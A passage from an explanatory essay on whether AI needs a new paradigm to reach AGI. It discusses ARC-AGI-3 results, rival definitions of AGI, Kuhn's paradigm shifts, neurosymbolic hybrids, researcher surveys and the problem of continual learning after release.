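The harness explains the gap between the two columns of ARC-AGI-3 scores, but it can't explain most of the rise within the standard column, from under 1% in March to 70.3% for one model and 79% for another by November. The models themselves must have changed, through better learning, training on similar games, or both.

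In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize attributed the models' scores of under 1% to recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's experiment suggests that forgetting caused some of the poor performance, but even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol performed far below Astra.

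Astra's records show that its better play involved inventing a compact notation for each game. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. When another harness let it write programs, Astra wrote one to find its way through a maze, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on screen. The games were new, and Astra built working descriptions of their rules as it played.

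Astra needed surprisingly little experience to do this. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The median counted only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than machines even after machines could win, and it says this did not happen.

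Astra was far less efficient in other ways. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 a game, compared with about $13 a game before bonuses for human testers. That cost will probably fall, but Astra also had a vast amount of training before its first move, which the action count leaves out. The result is therefore good evidence that a present system can learn a small, rule-governed world as quickly as people can, measured from when it first sees that world, but not that training such a system takes as little experience as raising a person.

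ARC Prize also declines to call Astra an AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score on its games would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. In a new job, colleagues disagree about the goal, the rules change, and the employee can't start over after a mistake.

### Brilliant and weak at the same time

GPT-5.6 Sol's proof and its puzzle scores are an extreme example of jagged intelligence, because few people could produce the proof but many can play the puzzle games. The proof settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if a network stays connected when you remove any one link, you can choose a set of loops in it that together use each link exactly twice.

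The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that "jagged" is the wrong word for AI's uneven performance because the pattern is predictable. Reasoning models do well in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where they have learned a lot and can get exact feedback on their answers. Where either is missing, developers have to collect the knowledge or build the checks, which is expensive. The paper says domain knowledge doesn't limit human reasoning in this way.

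That contrast is too strong, since a clever person who has never studied law also reasons badly about contracts. After the paper appeared, Astra learned the rules of dozens of games that use almost no outside knowledge, which counts against the paper's claim that models can't go far beyond what developers have prepared them for. But the broad pattern fits a good deal of evidence. The proofs of autumn 2026 came from a field where results can be checked perfectly, and METR found recent models poor at designing evaluations, where success is a matter of judgement.

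When a system's abilities are uneven, whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine kinds of thinking and 20 on the tenth. Its average is 92, which sounds superhuman, but it may be useless without help in a job that needs all ten. Someone who judges by the average will declare AGI much earlier than someone who judges by the lowest score. The leading definitions differ on how to combine scores, and on whether a system must already be skilled or be able to become skilled.

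### Rival definitions

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI is already here. They think general intelligence requires competence across many fields, with enough depth in each, and that we should infer it from behaviour, as we do with people. They don't think it requires perfection, skill at everything or a humanlike way of thinking. A physicist who can't cook still has general intelligence, and by the same standard, many of a language model's gaps wouldn't disqualify it.

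Chen and colleagues' case has become stronger because AI systems have improved so much. Its weakness is that some of the systems' gaps are unlike an inability to cook. Nearly everybody learns routines at work and remembers them the following week, and a person who couldn't would struggle to hold most jobs. The researchers can correctly reply that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent, but this shows that their definition is about whether a system has a mind of a certain quality, while many people use "AGI" to ask what the system could replace.

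The definition given by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is closer to the second question. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It can't fail at tasks an ordinary person can do, but it doesn't need to match Einstein, which Legg reserves for a later stage. He has suggested first testing a candidate on a wide range of ordinary tasks, then letting a team search for months for one that it fails. A single failure is enough to disqualify it, and present systems don't pass. Legg has long given even odds of reaching this stage by 2028. Of the definitions here, his is nearest to the working definition, which is the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, but it is slightly stricter about gaps.

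OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores notes that the ARC results don't settle whether Astra meets this definition, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from many occupations. ARC Prize calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence because, as Chollet originally argued, enough training can produce the skills. Its own definition requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition is more useful to an employer planning next year's hiring, because how a system acquired its skills doesn't affect the payroll.

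*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose four authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues for dropping the word "general". It says that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we hardly notice what we are bad at. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who plays poorly compared with programs that are fairly easy to write. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have replied that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can do only a tiny share of possible tasks.

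Both sides can be right because they are talking about different things. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand, but too slowly to ever finish a game. The proposed alternative is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things people can't. The test would be how fast it adapts. This standard is much more demanding than Legg's, and today's systems don't meet it.

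The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and AGI as an artificial scientist. Such a system would decide what to investigate, run experiments and learn about cause and effect, all with limited data and energy. Current models can find key ideas and carry out long proofs, but people have mostly chosen the problems. A model might therefore be close to Bennett's standard at carrying out research but still far from it at choosing what to research.

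### What each definition implies about a new paradigm

Whether AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, as the new-paradigm claim holds, depends on which of these systems "AGI" refers to.

| Definition of AGI | Do present systems meet it? | Does meeting it need a new paradigm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad competence with some depth | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most valuable work | Unsettled | Unclear, perhaps not |
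| Legg: everything people can typically do | No | Depends on the remaining gaps |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently | Only in small games | Depends on what counts as experience |
| Bennett: an artificial scientist | Not yet | He expects a mixture of methods |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | No | Its authors favour a different approach |

If Chen and colleagues are right about what AGI means, the claim is false, because developers have already built AGI by the present method. The claim is also doubtful under OpenAI's definition. Companies could collect training data and write tests for one occupation after another, at great expense, and eventually cover most valuable work without making a machine that learns like a person. This might be an inelegant way to reach AGI, but it would involve no breakthrough. The main difficulty would be work that nobody knows how to check,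 or that changes faster than developers can retrain the models.

Under Legg's definition, whether general intelligence requires a new paradigm depends on which gaps remain. Poor performance at ordinary computer use looks fixable with more practice, since a program can often check whether the task is done. Models' failure to retain what they learn at work may require a change in how developers build them, since their weights normally stay frozen after release. One persistent gap of this second kind would be enough to support the claim that a new paradigm is needed, however well the system did elsewhere.

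Under ARC Prize's definition, the answer depends almost entirely on what counts in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Astra learned its games with fewer actions than most people. If only those actions count as experience, and the result holds for skills outside such games, efficient learning of new tasks needs no new method. If the trillions of tokens in pre-training also count, current systems are so far behind people that improving the same method seems unlikely to close the gap. A defender of today's method can answer that pre-training does for a model what evolution did for the brain, and that a company pays for it only once, while the resulting model can learn many tasks.

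The comparison between pre-training and evolution is imperfect because evolution seems to have passed on a good way of learning and rather little knowledge, whereas pre-training provides a great deal of both. The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possible letters, so it can carry at most about 750 megabytes, much too little to hold the text of the internet. Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less is therefore a serious argument for a different method. But it is an argument about efficiency, so someone who wants to know only whether a machine can do the work has no reason to make learning from less text a condition for AGI.

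Bennett expects AGI to come from combining existing tools, chiefly search and approximation, the kind of pattern-fitting that neural networks do. He sees the use of data and energy as the bottlenecks. A reasoning model that tries many proofs and has a program check them already combines search and approximation, so whether his proposal counts as a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined. The paper proposing Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence points more clearly towards a change, since it recommends systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. But under its definition, a language model would also qualify if it learned quickly and well enough.

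These definitions also make it easy to move the goal. Someone could have claimed in March that no language model would learn a new game efficiently without a breakthrough, and could now say that games were never the point. ARC Prize guarded against this by stating in advance that a perfect score would fall short of AGI, but it also describes the gap it measures as a moving target. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Supporters of the new-paradigm claim could make their claim much easier to test if they named, before the first scores appear, an ARC-AGI-4 result that they think the present method cannot reach.

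## What counts as a paradigm shift in AI, and who thinks one is needed

Naming a result in advance would help test the claim that AI needs a new paradigm only if both sides agreed on what "the present method" is. Otherwise, a developer might reach the result with a slightly altered language model, and supporters of the claim would call the alteration a new paradigm while critics called it an improvement to the present method.

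### Kuhn's account, and how much of it fits engineering

The term "paradigm shift" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a 1962 book by the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and later said its most important meaning was a shared exemplar, a solved problem that students learn to imitate. In the wider sense, a paradigm also includes the concepts and standards that scientists share. In what Kuhn called normal science, scientists use their paradigm to solve further puzzles. He called results that don't fit anomalies. If enough serious anomalies build up, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may eventually replace the paradigm with a new one.

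A paradigm also affects which results look like anomalies. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* takes an example from Kuhn about substances that gain weight when roasted. Most seventeenth-century chemists saw little to explain, since roasting could change a substance's colour and volume and might change its weight too. The gain became a serious problem only after chemists began to treat weight as the measure of how much matter there was. Similarly, someone who judges a language model by its work sees the trillions of tokens used to train it as just an expense, while someone who compares that number with what a child needs may see it as a sign that the whole method is wrong.

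The idea that a new paradigm replaces the old one applies less well to AI. The Earth can't both move and stand still, so astronomers had to give up one of the theories. But two engineering methods can both work, and developers often combine them. Developers can also compare the methods on the same test, though they may still disagree about whether the test matters.

Engineers will adopt a better method even while the old one is improving, so a paradigm shift in AI doesn't require a crisis. AI is not in crisis at the end of 2026, when Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This progress makes developers less likely to abandon the present method soon, but it doesn't show that the method can reach AGI.

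### Four tests and three past changes

To judge whether a change in how developers build AI is basic enough to be a paradigm shift, one can ask whether it altered the architecture, the training objective (what training rewards), the source of the data, or when learning happens. The answer depends heavily on which of these tests one uses, as three famous changes show.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Most rival programs relied on visual features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges, and learned only how to combine them. AlexNet learned the features too. But like its rivals, it was trained to name the object in a picture, using the same labelled photographs.

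In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Earlier networks for translation mostly read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on the others, and training can process all of them at once. The first transformers learned from the same kind of translated sentences as earlier networks, with the same objective.

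Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 made famous in 2024, kept the transformer but changed how the model was trained. Developers rewarded answers that passed a check, and the model learned from its own attempts.

| Change | Architecture | Objective | Source of data | When learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, compared with hand-designed image features | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
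| Deep learning, compared with rules written by experts | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Transformer, compared with earlier translation networks | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, compared with pre-training | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |

Someone who judges by architecture will count the transformer as a paradigm shift and reasoning models as an improvement, while someone who judges by objectives will say the opposite. The answer also depends on the baseline. Deep learning passes one of the four tests when compared with its rivals of 2012, and all four when compared with the expert systems of the 1980s, which didn't learn. None of these three changes made models keep learning after release.

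The tests also don't measure how much a change achieves. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, suggested a way to judge this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They were discussing value functions, such as AlphaZero's forecast v, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends. A language model in reinforcement learning usually gets a score only when it finishes, so if it takes a wrong turn early in a ten-hour task, it learns nothing from the mistake until the end. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought developers could get the same results more slowly without them.

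By that standard, a value function is an improvement within the method, and a paradigm shift would make possible something the old method could not do at any affordable cost. Researchers often describe the returns to computing power with a curve such as

E = a + b · C^(−c)

where E is the error rate, C is the amount of computing, and a is the error that remains however much computing a developer adds. As an invented example, measure C in multiples of today's budget and let a = 0.10, b = 0.40 and c = 0.3. The error rate is 50% now, 30% with 10 times the computing, 20% with 100 times and 15% with 1,000 times. A new method that reaches 30% on today's budget saves a factor of ten, which a rich company could match by buying chips. A new method that reaches 5% does something the old one never will.

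Nobody knows the value of *a* for the abilities that matter most. Curves with quite different values of *a* can fit the same few measurements, so two researchers can look at the same progress and disagree about whether it will stop short.

### Is a language model with a proof checker a new paradigm?

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols as a calculator or a proof checker does. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling alone is not enough and that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols.

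Marcus reads recent successes as support for hybrids. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, which uses Lean, and AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a program for geometric deduction, had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus (2024) used both to argue that AI's future is neurosymbolic in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He made the same case about two general-purpose models that can write and run code in a later post, preserved in Neon Vagabond's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus stressed its dependence on Lean, which he called a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system".

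Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested in mathematics because they recognise that the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Symbolic programs can also be useful without a language model. Shreyas Srinivas wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* in January 2026 that older automatic provers had excelled in one large collaborative project where modern AI was nearly useless. Another project, he wrote, had solved an open problem with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions.

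Adding a proof checker such as Lean changes little on the four tests. If developers use it to score attempts in training, they are doing reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a method already used to train reasoning models. If the model calls it while working, neither the objective nor when the model learns changes. The architecture changes only if Lean counts as part of the system along with the network.

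A better test of whether a language model needs a symbolic system is how well it performs without one. In 2024, DeepMind's hybrid systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the Olympiad. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, the gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language and using no proof checker during the contest. So a language model did not need a symbolic system while solving problems of that difficulty.

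The Riemann proof is a harder case. It is far too long for any referee to check by hand, so without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust it so soon. But Alpöge and Claude seem to have found the main argument before they formalised it, and checking work with Lean doesn't give a person a new kind of mind. Researchers would have to repeat the work without Lean to learn how much it contributed to the discovery.

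Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 and had few other uses. The comparison fits Lean better than Claude, since models in Claude's family also write software and process contracts. His doubts about fields that have nothing like Lean are more convincing. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, also questions the sales pitch that mastering mathematical reasoning means mastering intelligence, and notes that Enlightenment thinkers had already tried to put mathematics at the centre of all knowledge.

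Counting these successes as neurosymbolic also makes it harder to argue that AGI still needs a shift to hybrids. Belle and Marcus describe the neurosymbolic approach as a "broad church". If that includes a language model that calls Lean, the shift has already happened, and hybrids can't be the missing ingredient. If AGI instead needs a deeper hybrid, with symbols and rules built into how the model itself reasons, the Riemann proof is weak evidence for it. Marcus can consistently call today's hybrids a first step, but he would then need to describe the next one.

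### Why many researchers expect scaling to fall short

In a survey of 475 people, published in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). People cite this figure more often than any other to argue that something new is needed. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

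A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these respondents chose whether to take part. The question's wording matters more. "Current approaches" covered all of AI, and respondents in early 2025 may or may not have included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was only a few months old. Someone who expected AGI to need a dozen modest improvements could also have answered "unlikely". The survey therefore shows that most respondents doubted that more of the same would be enough, which is a weaker claim than that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough.

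The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the report identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. The researchers answered before the results of 2026, which weakened some of these objections more than others. Planning is a much weaker objection now that agents complete half of the tasks that take a person about a working week. Continual learning remains an objection because models' weights are still frozen at release.

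In TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticises companies for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the systems. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats an older, harsher complaint from Chollet that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the industry put too much into language models.

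Sutskever shares some of that worry, although he did as much as anyone to make scaling work. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment, and soon they were all doing the same thing. But text for pre-training is finite, and he doubted that scaling up another 100 times would transform what models can do. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

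Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution may explain part of that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared people specifically for algebra or programming, which are recent inventions. People still learn these from little data, so he infers that they have a better general method of learning.

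This argument is serious but not conclusive. Algebra might reuse older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, so evolution may have helped more than he allows. Since he spoke, Astra has learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people needed. This suggests that a model with enough training can learn some new things quickly, although Astra needed that training first.

Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them. He argued that research doesn't always need the largest computers, since AlexNet needed two graphics chips and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only as people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a good idea may need far more computing power to prove than to try. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe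 Superintelligence, would recognise the next transformer without the computing power of larger laboratories. Sutskever replied that those laboratories use much of their computing power to run products, and that his company had enough for research to show whether its ideas were right.

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that a deal with Nvidia would increase the company's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". The company had not yet released a notable model or paper, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested a month later that a first model might be close. Nvidia invested after seeing the secret research, which is some evidence that it is promising, but Nvidia also sells the chips, so it may have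 had another reason to invest. Outsiders can't tell which of the four tests the research would pass until they can examine it.

### Deutsch's missing theory

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing step is philosophical. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he argued that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He said people are general because they create new explanations. They can't get these from data alone, because any set of data fits many explanations, so they have to guess and then criticise their guesses. He thinks this can't be programmed yet because nobody knows how people do it.

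One of Deutsch's examples is the calendar. Until the end of 1999, every current calendar he had seen gave a year beginning with 19, yet he fully expected the next one to begin with 20 because he understood how calendars work. Extending the observed pattern would have given the wrong answer. A critic could answer that a system with enough history books would find the longer pattern. Deutsch would say that something must still decide which of many patterns to extend.

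One objection to Deutsch is that evolution produced people without any theory of explanation, so developers might also succeed by trial and error. They already train models whose workings they don't understand. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker looks a little like guessing and criticism, because the model generates an argument and the checker rejects it if a step fails. Deutsch could reply that evolution took billions of years and that a checker can't determine whether a valid argument explains anything.

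Deutsch has also set a standard based on motivation rather than proofs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked whether a future GPT-8 would count as generally intelligent if it worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. In a response published in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says one can't test for AGI as one tests software. He holds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences from their histories of making those choices.

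The results of 2026 count against part of this view. The new code in the Unique Games proof looks like a good guess at a solution, and the model found it without a philosophical theory of guessing. But the results don't contradict the part about motivations, because people posed all the famous problems. The November preprint on quantum gravity wouldn't change that even if it turns out to be right, because a physicist chose the problem and worked on it with Astra.

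### Why present methods might be enough

OpenAI is the most prominent company to suggest that the present method has already brought AGI within reach. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra marks the beginning of the "AGI era", and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI was launching a product, so its slogan is weak evidence, but there is a reasonable case for AGI being within reach without it.

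The case against needing a paradigm shift rests mainly on the record of supposed barriers. Leading models went from finding ARC-AGI-3 nearly impossible to mostly solving it in eight months. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner asked him how many more years AI would need to prove it. He warned against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. Developers got these results with the present method. If it keeps overcoming obstacles that people thought would require a breakthrough, the next such prediction becomes harder to trust.

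The record is less impressive for work that nobody can score automatically, and most of the barriers that fell quickly were in mathematics, programming and games. But in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the things one can definitely test include making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the present method might not need to reach AGI itself, because AI systems could use it to search for the next method.

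In that case, AGI would need a new paradigm, but people wouldn't have to discover it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI systems can't yet make such a discovery themselves. Even so, the possibility weakens any argument that AGI is far off because it needs a breakthrough.

A person can believe that deep learning is enough and still expect breakthroughs. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on AlexNet with Sutskever, said in a 2020 interview that deep learning would be able to do everything, but that it would need quite a few more conceptual breakthroughs like the transformer. He was predicting several new paradigms by the architecture test, but none if only a move away from neural networks counts.

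### Can "new paradigm" mean whatever worked?

Because of that ambiguity, some critics say the claim that AI needs a new paradigm can never be proved wrong. When a system succeeds, people who make the claim can point to something new in it, such as a proof checker or a longer chain of thought, and say this was the breakthrough they had asked for. Believers in the present method can likewise describe any change, however deep, as another kind of scaling. Sutskever admitted to Patel that if someone found a whole other way of training models, it would be ambiguous whether to call it scaling.

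Changing a claim after awkward evidence isn't always a mistake, though. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves. Astronomers looked and saw no shift. Copernicans replied that the stars must be enormously far away, which sounded like an excuse. But this also implied that better instruments would find a very small shift, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured one of about a third of an arcsecond.

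A revised claim about AI should be judged the same way. Marcus's view includes a prediction of this kind, that AI will advance fastest where programs can check the results. He says he made it in 2024, and the proofs of 2026 fit it well. In July 2024 he also wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", and that prediction failed. The first prediction should count in his favor and the second against him. Relabelling a successful language model as neurosymbolic should earn no credit, because it adds no new prediction.

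Both sides could prevent most of the redefinition by writing a dated description of the present method. In December 2026, that method is roughly a transformer-based network that developers pre-train mainly on text and other human data, train further with reinforcement learning, connect to tools and freeze at release. Larger networks, better notes and more proof checkers would all count as the same method, but a system that kept updating its weights as it worked, or one that learned mainly by acting in the physical world, would not.

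A supporter of the claim would then name something this method won't achieve even with, say, 100 times the computing power. One candidate is designing evaluations of AI that experts choose to use without knowing who designed them, since METR's staff judged none of the recent models' attempts useful. If a system that uses this method succeeds, that version of the claim is wrong. If the method still fails with the extra computing power, but a system with a different architecture, objective, data source or time of learning succeeds, the claim has passed a real test.

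## Learning after release: the case for continual learning

Developers freeze a model's weights at release, so anything it learns on the job has to be stored outside the weights. Suppose a building-supplies company hires Maya to process invoices and gives the same work to an AI agent on the same day. In the first week, the agent does much better because its training covered accounting rules and dozens of languages, while Maya has to ask where the files are.

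In the third week, both pay an invoice that a timber merchant corrects the next day. A colleague explains that this merchant often sends corrections, so from then on Maya waits before paying its invoices. By the third month she has noticed that the mistakes follow rushed end-of-month orders, and she starts checking other suppliers' invoices from those days too. By the sixth month she can glance at an invoice and suspect something is wrong, though she would struggle to write down how she does it.

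The agent has the same weights in its sixth month as on its first day. Without saved notes, it will pay the timber merchant too early again. If it keeps notes, it may have 300 lines of them, including one about the merchant, but it reads them each morning with the same abilities it started with. It lacks continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience without losing what it knew before.

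### How few examples a job provides

Maya closes the monthly accounts only six times in six months. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten imagined an agent that learns 100 times more slowly than a person, so it needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of 5 or 10. Such an agent would need nearly 42 years to see 500 monthly closings.

Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, but developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a model to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He concludes that robotics mainly lacks a system that learns as well as a person does.

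Models can learn quickly from a few examples in the conversation, as Astra did with unfamiliar games, but they need far more data to learn by changing their weights. An AI company could make up for this by pooling experience, since an agent working at 1,000 companies would see 1,000 monthly closings in a month. But the companies would have to share their records, and a lesson about one firm's timber merchant may be wrong for other firms' merchants.

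### Why new training overwrites old training

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned before. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that it still occurs in large language models.

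A network with two weights is enough to produce it. Suppose it predicts how many days a parcel will take:

days = w₁ + w₂ · s

where s is 1 for a parcel sent overseas and 0 for a domestic one. Overseas parcels really take 10 days and domestic ones take 2. Both weights start at zero, and the training repeatedly nudges them in whichever direction reduces the error.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Domestic prediction | Overseas prediction |
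|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on overseas parcels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After further training on domestic parcels | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| After training on both together | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Training on the domestic parcels lowered w₁ to 2, and the new data didn't show that overseas predictions also depended on it. The last row shows that the network could store both facts. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes the same point about larger networks. Networks that forget one task while learning another do well on both when trained on them jointly, so the forgetting comes from how they learn.

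A model that keeps learning can quickly lose what it learned earlier. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) tested a language model with a large memory whose weights could change as it read, while its other weights stayed fixed. The model read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including mathematics, law, medicine and patents. It got better at predicting text from each field while reading it, but reading later fields often erased the gain. Maya would have a similar problem if learning the new expenses system made her forget how to read an invoice.

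### Context, notes and retraining

Developers have three main substitutes for continual learning. One is to keep everything in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. The model can use a correction in the window immediately, without training.

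Long windows use a lot of memory, because the model stores a set of numbers for every token so that later tokens can refer back to it. Charles O'Neill and Harry Partridge of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) that this store soon takes up more memory than the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a third of a megabyte per token is realistic. The weights occupy about 140 gigabytes, so the store overtakes them at around 420,000 tokens. One estimate puts a year of a teacher's speech at 10 million tokens. Half of that would need about 1.7 terabytes, and storing what Maya reads would take more.

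Agents therefore summarise old material or write notes to files, which is the second substitute. Anthropic sells a feature called dreaming, which checks and improves an agent's notes between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that the legal AI company Harvey raised its agents' completion rates about sixfold in tests of the feature, so the agents had been completing at most about one task in six. The agents' notes included workarounds for awkward file types, which are easy to state in a sentence. Another customer, quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, reports 97% fewer first-attempt errors and calls this "continuous learning".

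These success stories come from a seller, but notes plausibly do prevent repeated mistakes. They are worse at conveying judgement, including judgement about when a note matters. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay favourable to notes, describes the model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored.

The third substitute is periodic retraining. Developers can continue training from the existing weights instead of starting over, and mix in older material to limit forgetting. In this sense, ChatGPT as a product has learned from its mistakes over the years. But the developers choose what the model learns, the changes reach users months later, and a shared model is not a suitable place to store facts about one company's suppliers.

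For small changes, developers can freeze the model and train an add-on for each customer. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares the add-on to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

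### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that context and notes can't replace real learning. He calls his point narrow and warns readers not to conclude from it that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example of what should count as learning. Over a million games against itself, it gains new abilities, and each makes later ones possible. He says the harder problem in continual learning is building new knowledge, although people discuss it as if the problem were losing track of information. For example, a 15-year-old couldn't do the work of a 35-year-old expert with any system of notes.

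His next premise concerns what a model can learn by imitation. Suppose we train a transformer to predict the moves of another program while that program learns the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. If we then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play, it may play as well as the program did at any stage the transformer observed. To keep improving after that, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the program achieved by changing its own weights millions of times.

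Byrnes holds that no practical transformer can do this. Each time a model produces a token, its calculation passes through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100. Earlier research suggested that a model can imitate a few steps of training within that calculation, but imitating millions is a very different task. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would find the learning rule, but no real computer could run such an imitator.

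Pre-training mostly teaches a model to imitate people, whose brains kept changing while they wrote. Byrnes therefore expects a language model to imitate someone well as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a well-documented branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect it to imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

Reinforcement learning isn't imitation, and Byrnes counts AlphaZero as an example of real learning, but developers stop that training at release too, which leaves the model as fixed as before. To get around this, reinforcement learning would have to teach the model how to learn without changing its weights, which Byrnes says a transformer can't do at any useful scale. He argues this part less fully. He says he believes nobody can turn the later training of language models into real continual learning, but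 his post is mainly about imitation.

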